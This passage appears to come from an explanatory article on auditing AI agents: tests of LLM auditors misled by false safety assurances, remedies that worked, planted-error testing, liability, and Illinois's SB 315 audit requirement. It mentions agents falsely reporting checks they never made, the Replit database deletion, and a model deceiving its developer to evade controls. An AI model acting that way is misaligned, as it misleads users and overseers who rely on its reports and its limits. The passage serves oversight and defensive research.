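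The models seem to have checked alarms more often than assurances. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79 per cent of the claims in the false alarms and 76 per cent of those in the false assurances. It could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check. Difficulty may also explain some of the difference, because showing that a check is absent can be harder than finding one that is present.

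For these auditors, false reassurance was a greater danger than false alarms, which can lead people to ignore a system. The experiment covered only short C and C++ functions, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning, so it does not show how often models would miss fraud in an agent's trace. But an auditor reading a trace could make the same mistake by seeing "bank details match" and moving on without checking who last changed them.

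Reading the auditor's explanation would not fully solve this problem, because the reasons a model gives for an answer may differ from what produced that answer.

### Which remedies worked

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make the auditor more careful. The most promising at first, presenting every assurance as a claim that still needed verification, raised the detection of flaws under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent. But when they repeated the test on new functions, detection rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The first result was probably exaggerated because they had chosen the best of four prompts on the same functions they used to measure its effect.

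Printing the contradicting line of code right beside a false assurance had no effect. Removing all assurances did not help either, and made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true.

Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and the auditor then received a list of the claims the code contradicted. In a test planned beforehand, with 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, without changing its accuracy when the notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78 to 84 per cent, but chance could explain that increase.

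On the same 300 pairs, the false assurances had reduced deepseek-chat's detection by only about 6 percentage points, while the separate check raised it by twice as much. The check may therefore have done more than correct false claims. A list of contradicted safety claims could itself make an auditor suspect a flaw in the function.

The remedy also doubles the calls to the model, and the checker makes mistakes. In another test, deepseek-chat wrongly rejected 45 per cent of the true warnings but only 2 per cent of the true assurances. Operators should therefore let such a checker challenge assurances but not delete warnings. For bank details, ordinary software can often check more reliably by comparing the account with a record that the agents can't change.

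### Testing auditors with planted errors

The owner can measure an auditor's miss rate by planting errors, just as they could measure the bookkeeper's. If the owner plants 50 false bank details and the auditor catches all of them, the miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test should also include harmless changes of bank details, to measure false alarms.

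*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a way to plant errors in a run. Software chooses a step at random, restarts the agent there and instructs it to make a particular kind of mistake. The auditor then has to find the faulty step, which the researchers already know. An operator could stage deception similarly by instructing a copy of the paying agent to report a bank check that it never made.

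Planted errors can also test whether an auditor finds several faults at once. *POIROT* (2026) uses session logs from a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system, with faults planted in otherwise normal sessions. The auditor must identify every faulty agent and gets credit only if the full set is correct. With five agents there are 32 possible answers, so this is much harder than naming one suspect.

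Results from planted errors apply only to similar errors. An auditor that catches 50 crude forgeries may miss a careful one, and test writers are likely to plant mistakes they already know about. Real failures found by sampling or reconstruction can provide new errors to plant.

### Who audits and who answers for harm

The operator usually has the best access to the trace and knows what the agents should have done. But the operator chose the agents' permissions and may prefer to blame the model. The vendor knows the software better and may have seen the same failure at other customers, but has an interest in blaming the operator's settings. Both the customer's choices and the vendor's defaults contributed to the Replit database deletion.

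An independent auditor has less reason to favour either side, but someone has to pay the auditor and provide the records. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an outside organisation can examine a large incident. A small firm that loses $4,800 is unlikely to get such an investigation, because the investigation could easily cost more than the firm lost.

Finding the failing step doesn't determine who must pay. The small firm bears the loss first, because it has sent the money to a thief and still owes its supplier. Whether it can recover some of the money from the vendor depends on the contract and the applicable law. A trace could help the firm's claim by showing, for example, that the vendor's software failed to enforce a limit the owner had set.

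### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois will require independent audits of the largest AI developers, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin a year later.

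The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material failure to comply. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

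These rules reduce some of the conflicts of interest that arise when a developer pays for its own audit. But according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and the internal controls it uses to comply. The auditor examines how the developer manages catastrophic risk and does not have to test how a customer has set up an agent.

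The act's threshold for catastrophic risk also excludes ordinary losses. A single incident must cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes theft by false pretence committed without meaningful human oversight, which resembles some of the frauds described above. But one incident would have to involve more than 208,000 payments of $4,800 to reach $1 billion.

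Deception of users also receives little attention. Developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that falsely tells a bookkeeper it has checked a bank account would not meet this definition.

The small firm would also have no claim under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it and private parties have no right to sue, according to Wilson Sonsini. The owner could instead ask for protections in the vendor contract, including access to complete traces, the results of tests with planted errors, and a clear statement of who pays when the software exceeds its permissions. The owner may lack the bargaining power to get all of this, but the vendor's answers would at least show which checks the owner still has to provide.
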